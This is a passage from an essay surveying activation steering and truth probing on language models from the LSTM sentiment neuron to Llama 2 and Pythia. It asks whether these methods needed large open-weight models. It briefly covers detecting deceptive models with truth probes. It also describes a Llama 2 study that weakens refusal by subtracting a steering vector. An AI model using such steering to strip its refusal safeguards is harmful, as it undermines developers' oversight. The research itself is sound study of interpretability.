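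This is also a problem for premise 3. If experiments on weak models teach researchers very little, most of this work was a poor use of time, and the people doing it evidently didn't think so. One possible answer is that small models are good enough for studying basic mechanisms, as interpretability researchers often do, such as how a model copies a name from earlier in a sentence. An alignment researcher interested in deception might need a stronger model.

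Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure are part of the reason. They also accept that capable open models used to be scarce, and note that a few papers did study models scoring 70% or more. Their data on model size fit an explanation based on cost. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in interpretability papers. The ratio rose to 67.7 in 2022, when OPT and BLOOM were released, then fell to 4.8 in 2023 and rose to 10.3 in 2024. Researchers mostly did not study the very large models, and the gap narrowed when capable models became small enough to run.

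The survey measures the gap but not its cause, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues have some stake in the engineering explanation because they built a service to solve that problem. Researchers may also choose small models because experiments finish sooner, or because they want to compare their results with earlier papers that used the same model. All of these reasons would also have applied in 2020, when GPT-2 was small, familiar and open.

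### The gap in 2026

Open models now trail closed ones by much less than they did in the GPT-3 years. Outsiders waited 32 months after GPT-3 for a model they could get that beat it on most benchmarks and ran on a single GPU. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put the current lag at 6 to 12 months, using estimates from 2024 and 2025. The figure for late 2026 may be different.

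A shorter lag makes premise 1 less important for any method invented today, since outsiders wait only about a year for a comparable model. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from 2025 that let independent researchers do safety work on a system near the frontier. But R1 has 671 billion parameters, which would take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each, so most people who can download it can't run it on their own machines.

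Shared infrastructure is one way around this. NDIF, a service built by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, keeps large open models loaded on a cluster and runs experiments that researchers submit, so many people can read and change activations in the same copy of a model. It doesn't cover closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, though its developers have encouraged companies to offer the same kind of access to their own models.

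## Did the methods work on models that existed before LLaMA?

The open weights of 2019 were useful to alignment researchers only if activation-level methods worked on them. Some published experiments on older models were run when the models were new, while others later tested a 2023 method on them. Most concern a text's topic or sentiment (positive or negative), and one concerns truth.

### The sentiment neuron

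Researchers could control a language model through its activations before GPT-2 existed. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a one-layer LSTM with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model predicted text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, and training took about a month on four graphics cards.

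Radford and colleagues trained the model only on the text of the reviews, without sentiment labels. They then ran it on labelled sentences and trained a logistic regression to predict sentiment from the final activations, with a penalty that pushes most of the regression's weights to zero. Among the units that kept a large weight, one stood out. A threshold on its value alone classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly. A regression on all 4,096 units was only slightly more accurate, at 92.88%.

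Radford and colleagues then fixed this unit at +1 or −1 while the model generated text. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about blank packages and broken products. They published samples but didn't count how often the edit worked. Some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

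The model was much less useful outside product reviews. It did poorly at judging whether two image captions meant similar things, and its accuracy on reviews of local businesses barely improved as the regression received more labelled examples. Finding sentiment in a single unit was also partly luck. Radford and colleagues suspected that an LSTM's gates make such units more likely because they multiply activations entry by entry. Single entries have no special status in a transformer's residual stream, so anyone repeating the experiment on GPT-2 would have had to look for a direction instead.

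In 2019, at least one group came close to controlling an open transformer's output through its activations. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes two ways to produce fake reviews. The basic one fine-tunes GPT-2, an open transformer. The other sets the sentiment explicitly by fixing the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1, but it uses an LSTM that an expert has to train for the purpose. This control worked, but the paper does not apply it to GPT-2.

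### Plug and Play Language Models

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), based mainly at Uber AI, applied activation-level control to GPT-2 within a month of the full model's release. Their paper, *Plug and Play Language Models*, used the 355-million-parameter version (listed there as 345 million, an older count). The method, PPLM, changes the keys and values that GPT-2 stores for earlier tokens. A key determines how much attention a later token pays to an earlier one, and a value is the information the later token receives.

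PPLM needs a score for the property it is meant to produce. For a topic, the score comes from a list of words and is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to them as the next token. For sentiment, it comes from a one-layer classifier that reads the average of the model's activations. The method then goes through four steps for every token it writes:

1. Run the model forward and compute the score.
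2. Run backwards through the network to find the gradient g, the direction in which small changes to the keys and values raise the score fastest.
3. Move the keys and values a short way along g, and repeat the process three to ten times.
4. Run the model forward with the changed keys and values, and sample the next token.

If H stands for the stored keys and values and ΔH for the change to them, each update in the third step is

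ΔH ← ΔH + α·g / ‖g‖^γ,

where α sets the size of the step and γ controls how far the length of the gradient affects it. Left to itself, this procedure would soon produce nonsense that scores well. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalized predictions that differed too much from those of the unmodified model, and sampled each token from a blend of the two models' probabilities.

People judged the texts without knowing which method had produced each one. The table compares unmodified GPT-2 with three alternatives: generating several texts and keeping the one with the best score, changing the activations, and doing both. The fluency scale runs from 1 to 5.

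| Method | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Best of several texts | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Changed activations | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

PPLM clearly worked for topics, and it did more than insert the listed words. In a text steered towards science, GPT-2 wrote "question" and "philosophers" before it reached "laws", the first word from the list. Directly raising the listed words' output probabilities was less effective, with 35.7% of texts on topic against 47.8% for PPLM in the same comparison.

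The sentiment result is weaker. Changing the activations worked no better than generating several texts and keeping the best one, and it reduced fluency much more. Only combining the two methods gave a large gain.

Dathathri and colleagues also tried to reduce toxic language, which is closer to the concerns of alignment. They trained a classifier on toxic comments and followed its gradient in reverse. On prompts that other researchers had designed to provoke racist output from GPT-2, the share of toxic continuations fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts, each naming an ethnic or religious group, the rate fell from 10% to 6% for one and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third. *Taming the Beast* (2021) later applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a model built for conversation.

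PPLM came close to using a steering vector. Its sentiment classifier is a linear probe. If such a probe has two classes, the gradient of its score at the activation it reads always lies along the difference between the probe's weights for the two classes. Dathathri and colleagues could have added that difference to the activations at a fixed strength. Instead, they carried the gradient back into the keys and values and recalculated it for every token, so a 40-token passage took between 120 and 400 updates. Later work with fixed vectors showed that GPT-2 didn't require these repeated updates.

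### Vectors for whole sentences

*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani et al., 2022) steered the smallest GPT-2 by adding a fixed vector to its activations. For each target sentence, the researchers started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights frozen, until adding the vector made the model write the target. The method recovered sentences almost perfectly, so the right vector can make GPT-2 write nearly anything. But the result tells us little about how the model represents concepts, because each vector encodes only one sentence.

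Subramani and colleagues' experiments on sentiment are more relevant. They used arithmetic on the sentence vectors to get one vector that makes a sentence negative and another that makes it positive. They then added the negative vector to the vector for "i highly recommend this place!" at increasing strengths. The output didn't change at 0.5, 1 or 1.5, but at 2 the model wrote "i was very disappointed." Adding the positive vector at a strength of 2 changed "my goodness it was so gross" to "my goodness it was so good". They report that the sentiment often switches at a strength of 1.5.

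The first example changes the sentiment but also loses the recommendation and the place, while the second changes only the sentiment. Still, the smallest GPT-2, which outsiders could download in February 2019, had a usable direction for sentiment. The experiment took more work than subtracting two recorded activations, because every sentence vector needed its own round of gradient descent.

### Contrast-consistent search

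*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, the truth probe on Leong's list. The method reads activations instead of changing them, and it learns without labels showing which statements are true.

They first turn each question into a contrast pair, one version answering "Yes" and the other "No", and record the model's activations on both. The two recordings differ in an uninteresting way, because one text contains "Yes" and the other "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" recording and the average "No" activation from every "No" recording. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, training minimizes the average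 of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term rewards consistency, and the second penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. Some invented values show how they work together.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. The method can therefore separate the two kinds of statement, but someone has to work out by other means which kind is true.

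Burns and colleagues tested the probe with ten sets of questions on six models older than LLaMA, including GPT-J from 2021 and T5 from 2019. On average, the probe was 4 percentage points more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly without examples. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers. This second result matters more for alignment, because a method for catching a deceptive model must work when the model's output is false.

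Four points is a modest margin, and the direction may not represent knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, which is the wording. The probe then tends to find the next most prominent difference, which work from 2023 had shown need not be what the model knows. The probe can achieve a low loss with any feature that reliably takes opposite values in the two versions. The experiment is good evidence that pre-LLaMA models carried usable information about correct answers, but weaker evidence that they had a general direction for truth.

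### The cheese vector

The idea behind the simplest steering method for GPT-2 came from work on a network that moves a mouse through mazes. Turner was studying this 3.7-million-parameter network in January 2023. Langosco and colleagues had already trained it, so Turner's team only had to download it.

The first network the researchers studied controlled a mouse in a maze, and the first method they tried on it worked. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the mouse moved, the mouse mostly behaved as though the cheese weren't there. The vector also worked at other positions in the maze and, to a considerable extent, in other mazes.

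Adding the cheese vector, however, had little effect. The vector that draws the mouse to the top-right corner worked when added but did almost nothing when subtracted. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner. Each vector therefore worked mainly in one direction, whereas in the usual picture of a linear representation, moving either way along a direction strengthens or weakens a concept.

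Turner wrote down his 60% estimate for language models after seeing the cheese vector work on only a few mazes. He also gave a 50% chance that such edits would work on agents that play Atari games. In early March he cut the Atari estimate to 30% because several other vectors had failed in the maze, and five days later he raised it to 80% after further results. These large changes show how uncertain he was about where the method would work.

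Turner reasoned that if the first and simplest attempt could mostly remove cheese-seeking from a maze-solving network, a simple approach might also remove deception from a sophisticated model. That is a large extrapolation. But he had the idea of trying this on language models before Meta released LLaMA, and he got it from a network hundreds of times smaller than GPT-2 XL. Both facts count against the view that these methods had to wait for open-weight models and larger scale.

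### Activation Addition

Turner and colleagues call their method of steering with prompt differences Activation Addition. When the two prompts differ in length, they pad the shorter one with spaces so that they can subtract the recorded activations position by position. They then add the result to the activations at the first few token positions of the user's text. For "Love" minus "Hate", they did this before layer 6 of GPT-2 XL with a strength of 5. The published examples make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Turner and colleagues selected them from several continuations. They chose the best of 30 for the example that opened their first write-up, since they wanted a striking result without swearing, and the best of three for the others.

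The numbers for weddings are more reliable. Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a neutral opening about going up to a friend, and counted a continuation as a success if it contained a wedding-related word. Adding the vector at the best layer raised the success rate from about 2% to over 90%. The method already worked at the first layer, improved up to layer 6, and then became less effective. Weddings were an unusually good case, though. When GPT-3.5 judged texts on a range of other topics, steering raised the share on topic by only 5 to 20 percentage points, and it failed for art.

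Steering GPT-2 XL with an activation vector had a more selective effect than adding a word to the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared the two using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Steering changed perplexity to 0.875 times its normal value on sentences about weddings and 0.994 times on unrelated sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of the text gave 0.890 and 1.132, so it helped about as much with weddings but made unrelated sentences harder to predict. Random vectors of the same size as a working one had little visible effect on the output, so GPT-2 XL was responding to the vector's particular direction and not to just any disturbance of its activations.

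They also used "Love" minus "Hate" to reduce toxicity and reverse sentiment in two newer models, OPT (May 2022) and LLaMA-3-8B (2024). They measured toxicity by running an automatic scorer on continuations of 1,000 prompts, and used a classifier to check whether the model continued a film review with the opposite sentiment.

| Test | OPT, unsteered → steered | LLaMA-3-8B, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
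| Toxicity score | .134 → .112 | .114 → .108 |
| Positive review continued negatively | 17.5% → 43.2% | 13.8% → 26.8% |
| Negative review continued positively | 44.5% → 56.4% | 41.7% → 66.9% |

Steering lowered the toxicity score of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT by about 16% and that of LLaMA-3 by about 5%. Steered OPT was slightly less toxic than unsteered LLaMA-3. On sentiment, both models gained about 19 percentage points, averaged over the two steering directions. The newer model was thus no easier to steer on these tests, though it was less toxic to begin with.

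LLaMA-3 did better on text quality. On the toxicity prompts, steering raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8 for OPT but only from 6.3 to 6.7 for LLaMA-3. On the film reviews, steering multiplied disfluency by roughly 1.5 to 3 across the two models. Turner and colleagues also report beating several rival methods, but they took most of the rivals' scores from earlier papers that sampled text with different settings, so the comparisons between steered and unsteered versions of the same model are more trustworthy.

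### Where it failed

The method often failed for no obvious reason. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the text as hostile as before. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect, though their vector was about as large. One wedding vector produced broken sentences at a strength of 100, while "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at 2,000, and the team couldn't explain the difference.

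Turner and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 XL switch to French by adding a vector, the difference between "Je m'appelle" and "My name is". The model instead wrote in English that "appelle" was a mare and "appell" a donkey, and the team gave up on the vector after an hour. Another vector was meant to make the model follow every mention of a goose with a scream, but the model wrote garbled text about dying. The team concluded that they couldn't yet give conditional instructions in this way.

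These failures could have come from either the method or the model. OpenAI had filtered most pages in other languages out of GPT-2's training text, so the model may not have written French well enough for any vector to make it do so. GPT-2 XL was also poor at following instructions in ordinary prompts, so it may not have been capable of the behavior the goose vector was meant to produce. Testing the vectors on a stronger model could have shown which explanation was right.

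### Were topic and sentiment too shallow to matter?

Models released in 2019 were enough to control topic and sentiment. The smallest GPT-2 had a usable direction for sentiment, PPLM could control topics in the next size up, and the largest could be steered with a vector made by subtracting the activations of one forward pass from those of another. Turner and colleagues got their results on GPT-2 XL before repeating the experiments on GPT-J and the first LLaMA.

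A defender of the precondition explanation can accept all this and reply that topic and sentiment are shallow. A list of words is enough to define a topic, as PPLM showed, and sentiment is visible in the choice of adjectives. Tracking both also helps a model predict reviews. But a list of words can't identify true or sincere statements, so success with weddings may not be evidence about honesty. On this view, the experiments don't refute premise 2, which was always about more abstract concepts.

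This is a good reply, but the line between shallow and deep changes is less clear than it suggests. Turner's team steered GPT-2 XL with the difference between its activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France", and the model then sent the tower's visitors to the Vatican. This looks more like a change to a fact than a change of tone. However, slight variations on these prompts worked much less well, and the model may have written about Rome only because "Rome" was in the steering prompt. Toxicity is another intermediate case. It shows in the choice of words, but developers want to reduce it for alignment reasons, and PPLM did so on some prompts in 2019.

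A further reply is that GPT-2's text was too incoherent to judge the method by. In one unsteered continuation, GPT-2 XL wrote that the average American spends $1,000 a year on advertising, then that this meant $1,000 a month or $1,000 a week. A model that contradicts itself like this without steering shows little consistent sign of goals or honesty, so it is hard to tell whether a vector has changed either.

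For simple properties, better measurement solves the problem of incoherent output. Human judges in 2019 rated four times as many texts as on topic when PPLM was used, although they gave the unmodified model only 3.6 out of 5 for fluency. The perplexity test doesn't require coherent output, because it measures how well the model predicts text written by someone else. Incoherence is a much better reason for not having tested complex behaviour, such as keeping a secret or following a conditional instruction.

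According to both replies, the methods worked but the results would not have been worth much. But in 2023 Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL toward talking about love and weddings, and presented this as a promising sign for alignment, using weights that were more than three years old. The same demonstration would have been equally promising in 2020, unless it was valuable in 2023 because researchers could next try the method on better models.

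## Do abstract concepts become linear only in larger models?

Premise 2 now rests on concepts more abstract than topic and sentiment, above all truth. People who say that such concepts become linear with scale may mean any of four things:

- Knowledge: the model answers correctly when asked.
- Readability: a linear probe can classify new examples that resemble its training examples.
- Transfer: a direction found on one topic also works on others.
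- Control: moving activations along the direction changes the output.

A probe can read a concept accurately from a model's activations even if steering doesn't work or the probe fails on other topics. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The probes were over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. A probe can also be nearly perfect on statements about cities but fail on arithmetic, because it detects something that merely accompanies truth in the city statements. Catching a model's lies therefore requires a probe that transfers across topics, and preventing them also requires steering that works.

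### The Geometry of Truth

The main evidence that truth becomes linear with scale comes from Marks and Tegmark, who compared the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. They wrote simple statements that the models very probably knew to be true or false, so that a failure would suggest a problem with the representation rather than missing knowledge. One set is about which countries cities are in, another is about the meanings of Spanish words, and two more compare numbers between 51 and 99, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other sets contain statements with "not" inserted, or two city statements joined by "and" or "or". In the "and" set, each half is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so the whole statement is true half the time. They also ran tests on three messier sets from earlier work, the largest with 31,960 statements.

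A probe meant to detect truth might instead detect how probable a text is. In the city statements, truth and the probability that the 70B model assigns to the text correlate at 0.85. Adding "not" changes the correlation to −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". To train a probe on probability alone, Marks and Tegmark also made 10,000 texts that assert nothing in particular and end in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely.

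To find where the models store a statement's truth, the researchers ran each model on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a run where "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". If this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", the activation carried relevant information. The activations at the end of the statement, including the full stop, had this effect, so the researchers took their readings at the full stop.

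They then plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements separated clearly within each of the simple sets. The number comparisons changed most with size:

- In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty".
- In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones in both sets, but "larger than" and "smaller than" did so in opposite directions.
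- In the 70B model, both sets separated along a common direction.

We would expect the 13B pattern if the model's most prominent feature were whether the first number is larger. When it is, a "larger than" statement is true and a "smaller than" statement is false, so a probe trained on one set would misclassify the other. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features, large models represent more abstract concepts, and mid-sized models represent something in between.

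These plots can make a gradual change look sudden, though. They show only the two strongest sources of variation, so the 7B model may have a weaker direction for truth that doesn't appear in them. A similar progression takes place across the layers of the 13B model. The direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the one for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it further on, and aligned with it later. Anyone who looked only at an early layer would conclude that the model had no common direction for truth across the two sets.

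The transfer tests are stronger evidence than the plots. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on a few of the sets and tested them on all the others, using logistic regression, the difference in means and contrast-consistent search. Probes transferred better in larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with all three methods. In the 7B model, the difference in means transferred less well than the other two methods. Probes trained on probability did well on the translations but worse than chance on some sets in which true statements tend to be improbable. The models therefore represent more than probability, but the statements were too simple and uncontroversial to show whether the models represent what is true or what most people believe.

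### Turning false statements into true ones

To test control, Marks and Tegmark asked the 13B and 70B models to label Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE. They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements, or subtracted it for true ones. For false statements they measured

effect = (s′ − s₋) / (s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ and s₋ are the average values of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for true and false statements, and s′ is the average for false statements after the change. Suppose s₊ is 0.8, s₋ is −0.6 and s′ is 0.5. The effect is then 1.1 / 1.4, or about 0.79. A value of 0 means the change did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did real true ones. The test also requires transfer, because none of the probes had seen a translation.

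| Training statements | Method | 13B, false → true | 13B, true → false | 70B, false → true | 70B, true → false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | difference in means | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negations | logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | difference in means | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Cities and negations | contrast-consistent search | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
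| Larger than | logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
| Larger than | difference in means | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | difference in means | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | contrast-consistent search | .08 | .17 | .57 | 1.02 |
| Probable and improbable text | logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
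| Probable and improbable text | difference in means | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

How much size matters here depends on the method. With logistic regression, the average effect over the four sets of true and false statements rises from 0.24 at 13B to 0.79 at 70B. With the difference in means, it rises only from 0.72 to about 0.83, and seven of the ten individual results fall. Five of those falls are 0.04 or less, but the effect of the cities direction on false statements drops from 0.77 to 0.58. Someone who tried only logistic regression on the 13B model might have concluded that control over truth needed a bigger model, when the difference in means would have worked at 13B.

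The fall to .58 may have occurred simply because, compared with the other model, Marks and Tegmark changed less suitable activations in the 70B model. In that model, the activation at the full stop summarized the truth of city statements but not of Spanish translations, and the intervention test used translations.

The direction in the last row of the table, learned from probable and improbable text, classifies truth badly, but in the 13B model it changed the answers about as well as some of the truth directions did. This may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the translations. If so, part of the effect in the other rows could also come from probability.

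The experiment covers one family of models, and the intervention table leaves out the 7B version. The results therefore don't show whether the intervention can control models near the size of GPT-2 XL.

### From 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Billa tested smaller models, using five sizes of Pythia. EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order, so size is the main difference between them. Each of 23 concepts had two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and prompts built from fixed templates. Billa applied the model's final output step to the activations at every layer, a technique called the logit lens, and recorded how often the right word ranked first. A concept counted as steerable if the right word ranked first for more than 10% of the prompts at at least one layer. In a separate experiment, Billa added the difference in means and measured how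 much the target word's probability rose.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable (of 23) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean logit-lens accuracy at the best layer | .055 | .075 | .087 | .111 | .118 |
| Mean rise in probability from steering | .011 | .038 | .022 | .030 | .037 |

The number of concepts predicted to be steerable rises slowly with model size and levels off after 2.8B parameters. The measured effects of steering, however, more than triple between 160M and 410M, then dip and recover. The average effect at 410M is 0.038, slightly higher than at 6.9B. The predictions also correlate less strongly with the measured effects in the smallest model (0.42) than in the largest (0.86).

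GPT-2 XL is between the 1B and 2.8B models in size, and their counts were seven and nine, respectively. If only size mattered, GPT-2 XL should have had most of the directions that a model four times as large has.

The choice of concept mattered much more than model size. In Gemma-2-2B, steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.198 for continents and 0.167 for metal against wood, but had almost no effect for dangerous against safe, the concept on the list closest to alignment. Steering also failed for heavy against light and round against flat, which are as concrete as metal against wood, so abstractness doesn't seem to explain the failures. Which concepts respond also varies little between models. Logit-lens scores on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the effects of steering on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

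These tests cover only the next word, so they could miss a direction that changes the tone of a model's writing but doesn't make it name the tone. In Gemma-2-2B, steering raised the probability of the right word, "positive" or "negative", by only .019. But Subramani and colleagues had reversed the sentiment of whole sentences in the smallest GPT-2.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. When Billa steered Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris, intervening at the middle layer had no effect, but intervening at a layer near the end made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". In GPT-2 XL, steering had worked best at the middle layers, so a retrospective test has to try several layers.

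### Larger models can be harder to steer

If scale made concepts easier to steer, the effect of a steering vector should grow with size. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found the reverse. They took the chat versions of the same three Llama 2 models and built a vector from the difference between refusing a harmful request and complying with it. They added or subtracted it at one layer at a time and recorded how far the model's answers to multiple-choice questions shifted. The largest shift they could get shrank with size. They summarized it as

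y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B, so nearly all the decline comes between the two smaller models. Three adjustable constants are enough to fit three points, however, and the formula shouldn't be trusted at other sizes.

Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra layers in a larger model weaken the vector's effect. They left stronger vectors and steering at several layers at once to future work, so larger models may only need stronger steering. They also tested only one behaviour, refusal, and subtracting the vector to reduce it worked much better than adding the vector to increase it. Since developers already train chat models to refuse, there may be little room to make them refuse more.

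Larger models also stop doing better when the comparison holds knowledge fixed. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They used linear maps to find a direction for each category, then checked whether the directions classified items correctly and whether adding them changed the model's answer. For this comparison, they kept only facts that all four models knew. The table gives averages over five domains (locations, research topics, people, organizations and organisms).

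| Model | Right category | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | .85 | .57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .76 | .49 |
| Qwen3 8B | .82 | .41 |
| Qwen3 14B | .78 | .30 |

Within each family, the smaller model did better on both measures. This suggests that larger models often look more linear partly because they have learned more facts, although keeping only shared facts favours easy ones, and even the smallest of these models is twice the size of GPT-2 XL. On locations alone, the 3B model scored .76 and the Llama 8B model .70, so knowledge of places seems to become linear without a large model. Sakata and colleagues also cite Gurnee and Tegmark, who found linear representations of both space and time.

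The directions in these models were largely domain-specific, even at 14B parameters. The hierarchy of athletes had a similar shape to the hierarchy of places but occupied a different part of activation space. Greater scale therefore does not make every concept transfer between topics.

### Why would a concept have a direction at all?

The theories of how linear representations arise give some idea of what a small model could or couldn't have. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from the way a language model chooses its next token. The model turns the text x into a vector f(x), has a vector g(y) for every possible token y, and multiplies the two to get a score. After converting scores to probabilities,

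log [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

The same formula holds for "man" and "woman". If the ratio depends only on how common each gender is when a text gives no clue to gender, then it is the same for both pairs on such texts. The differences g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) then have the same product with f(x) for every such text x. They are therefore equal within the space those f(x) span, and their shared value is a direction for gender.

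Other texts do settle the gender, and the wrong word should then have a probability close to zero, which requires a very large difference in scores. Jiang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the task, that as gradient descent produces such large differences, it turns the vectors for a concept towards a single direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the directions for one concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. In Llama 2 7B, matching concepts were also better aligned than unrelated ones, though far less closely than in the simulations.

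This argument doesn't depend on the model being large, or even a transformer, but it does assume that the concept helps predict the next token. Gender helps predict whether the next word is "king" or "queen", but it is less obvious why representing truth would help a model predict text. The argument also concerns vectors at the end of the network, whereas people usually steer in the middle.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. In a collection of news articles, 2.1% of the events that annotators could classify with certainty had not happened. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high. A model that detects one false statement can therefore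 better predict the next claim.

They built a miniature version of this situation. Every training text has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as a country's capital followed by a politician's nationality. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which kind of text it is reading saves the model

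H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the last token. The saving is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits at 0.99, the value in the main experiments.

Even that small reward was enough for the transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, which had one layer, one attention head and activations of 256 numbers. It first memorized the facts, then more slowly learned to separate true texts from false ones along a line. Their analysis of a still simpler model shows how this can happen. The layer computes the attribute it expects and subtracts the one it reads. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a short vector. Layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard length, then amplifies whatever else is in that vector, including the prediction of the second attribute. The model is therefore more confident in that prediction after a true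 statement. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling, no line separates true from false in this model.

In principle, then, a small network can have a truth direction. But "true" here means only the attribute that most often follows a subject in training, and the miniature world contains only one kind of statement. The order of learning matters more for GPT-2, because a model has to memorize facts before it can compare a statement with them. A model that has memorized few facts would have little on which to base a truth direction.

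### Alignment between contexts

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, deal with transfer directly. They measure α, the cosine similarity between a concept's direction in one context and its direction in another. For a probe trained in the first context, the error in the second is roughly

Φ(−kα),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k says how far apart the two classes lie relative to their spread. With k = 2, a value chosen for illustration, the errors are as follows.

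| Alignment α | Error in the new context |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 98% |

The bottom row corresponds to the number comparisons in Llama 2 13B, where the two sets separated in opposite directions. Intermediate values of α give intermediate errors, so transfer can improve gradually as a model's directions become more aligned.

For a simple network with two concepts and no nonlinear steps, Yang and colleagues solved the course of training exactly. The alignment ends at

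α = (1 − √(ab)) / (1 + √(ab)),

where a and b measure how strongly the effect of one concept depends on the other, in the inputs and in the targets respectively. If both are 0.1, α is about 0.82. If both are 0.5, it is 0.33. The width of the network doesn't enter the formula. Depth has an influence in their deeper networks, because extra layers bring α closer to the alignment already present in the targets. But GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Llama 2 13B has 40, so a lack of depth can't be what sets GPT-2 XL apart.

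In this theory, longer training doesn't always help, because alignment can peak and then fall back to its final value. Networks that start with smaller weights reach a higher peak. These results come from much simpler systems than language models, but the theory's implication that nonlinear steps weaken alignment has some support in a real language model. When the researchers removed one such step from a small Gemma 4 model, probes for differences between languages transferred at least as well as before for 17 of 18 language pairs, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

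### Size, data or training length?

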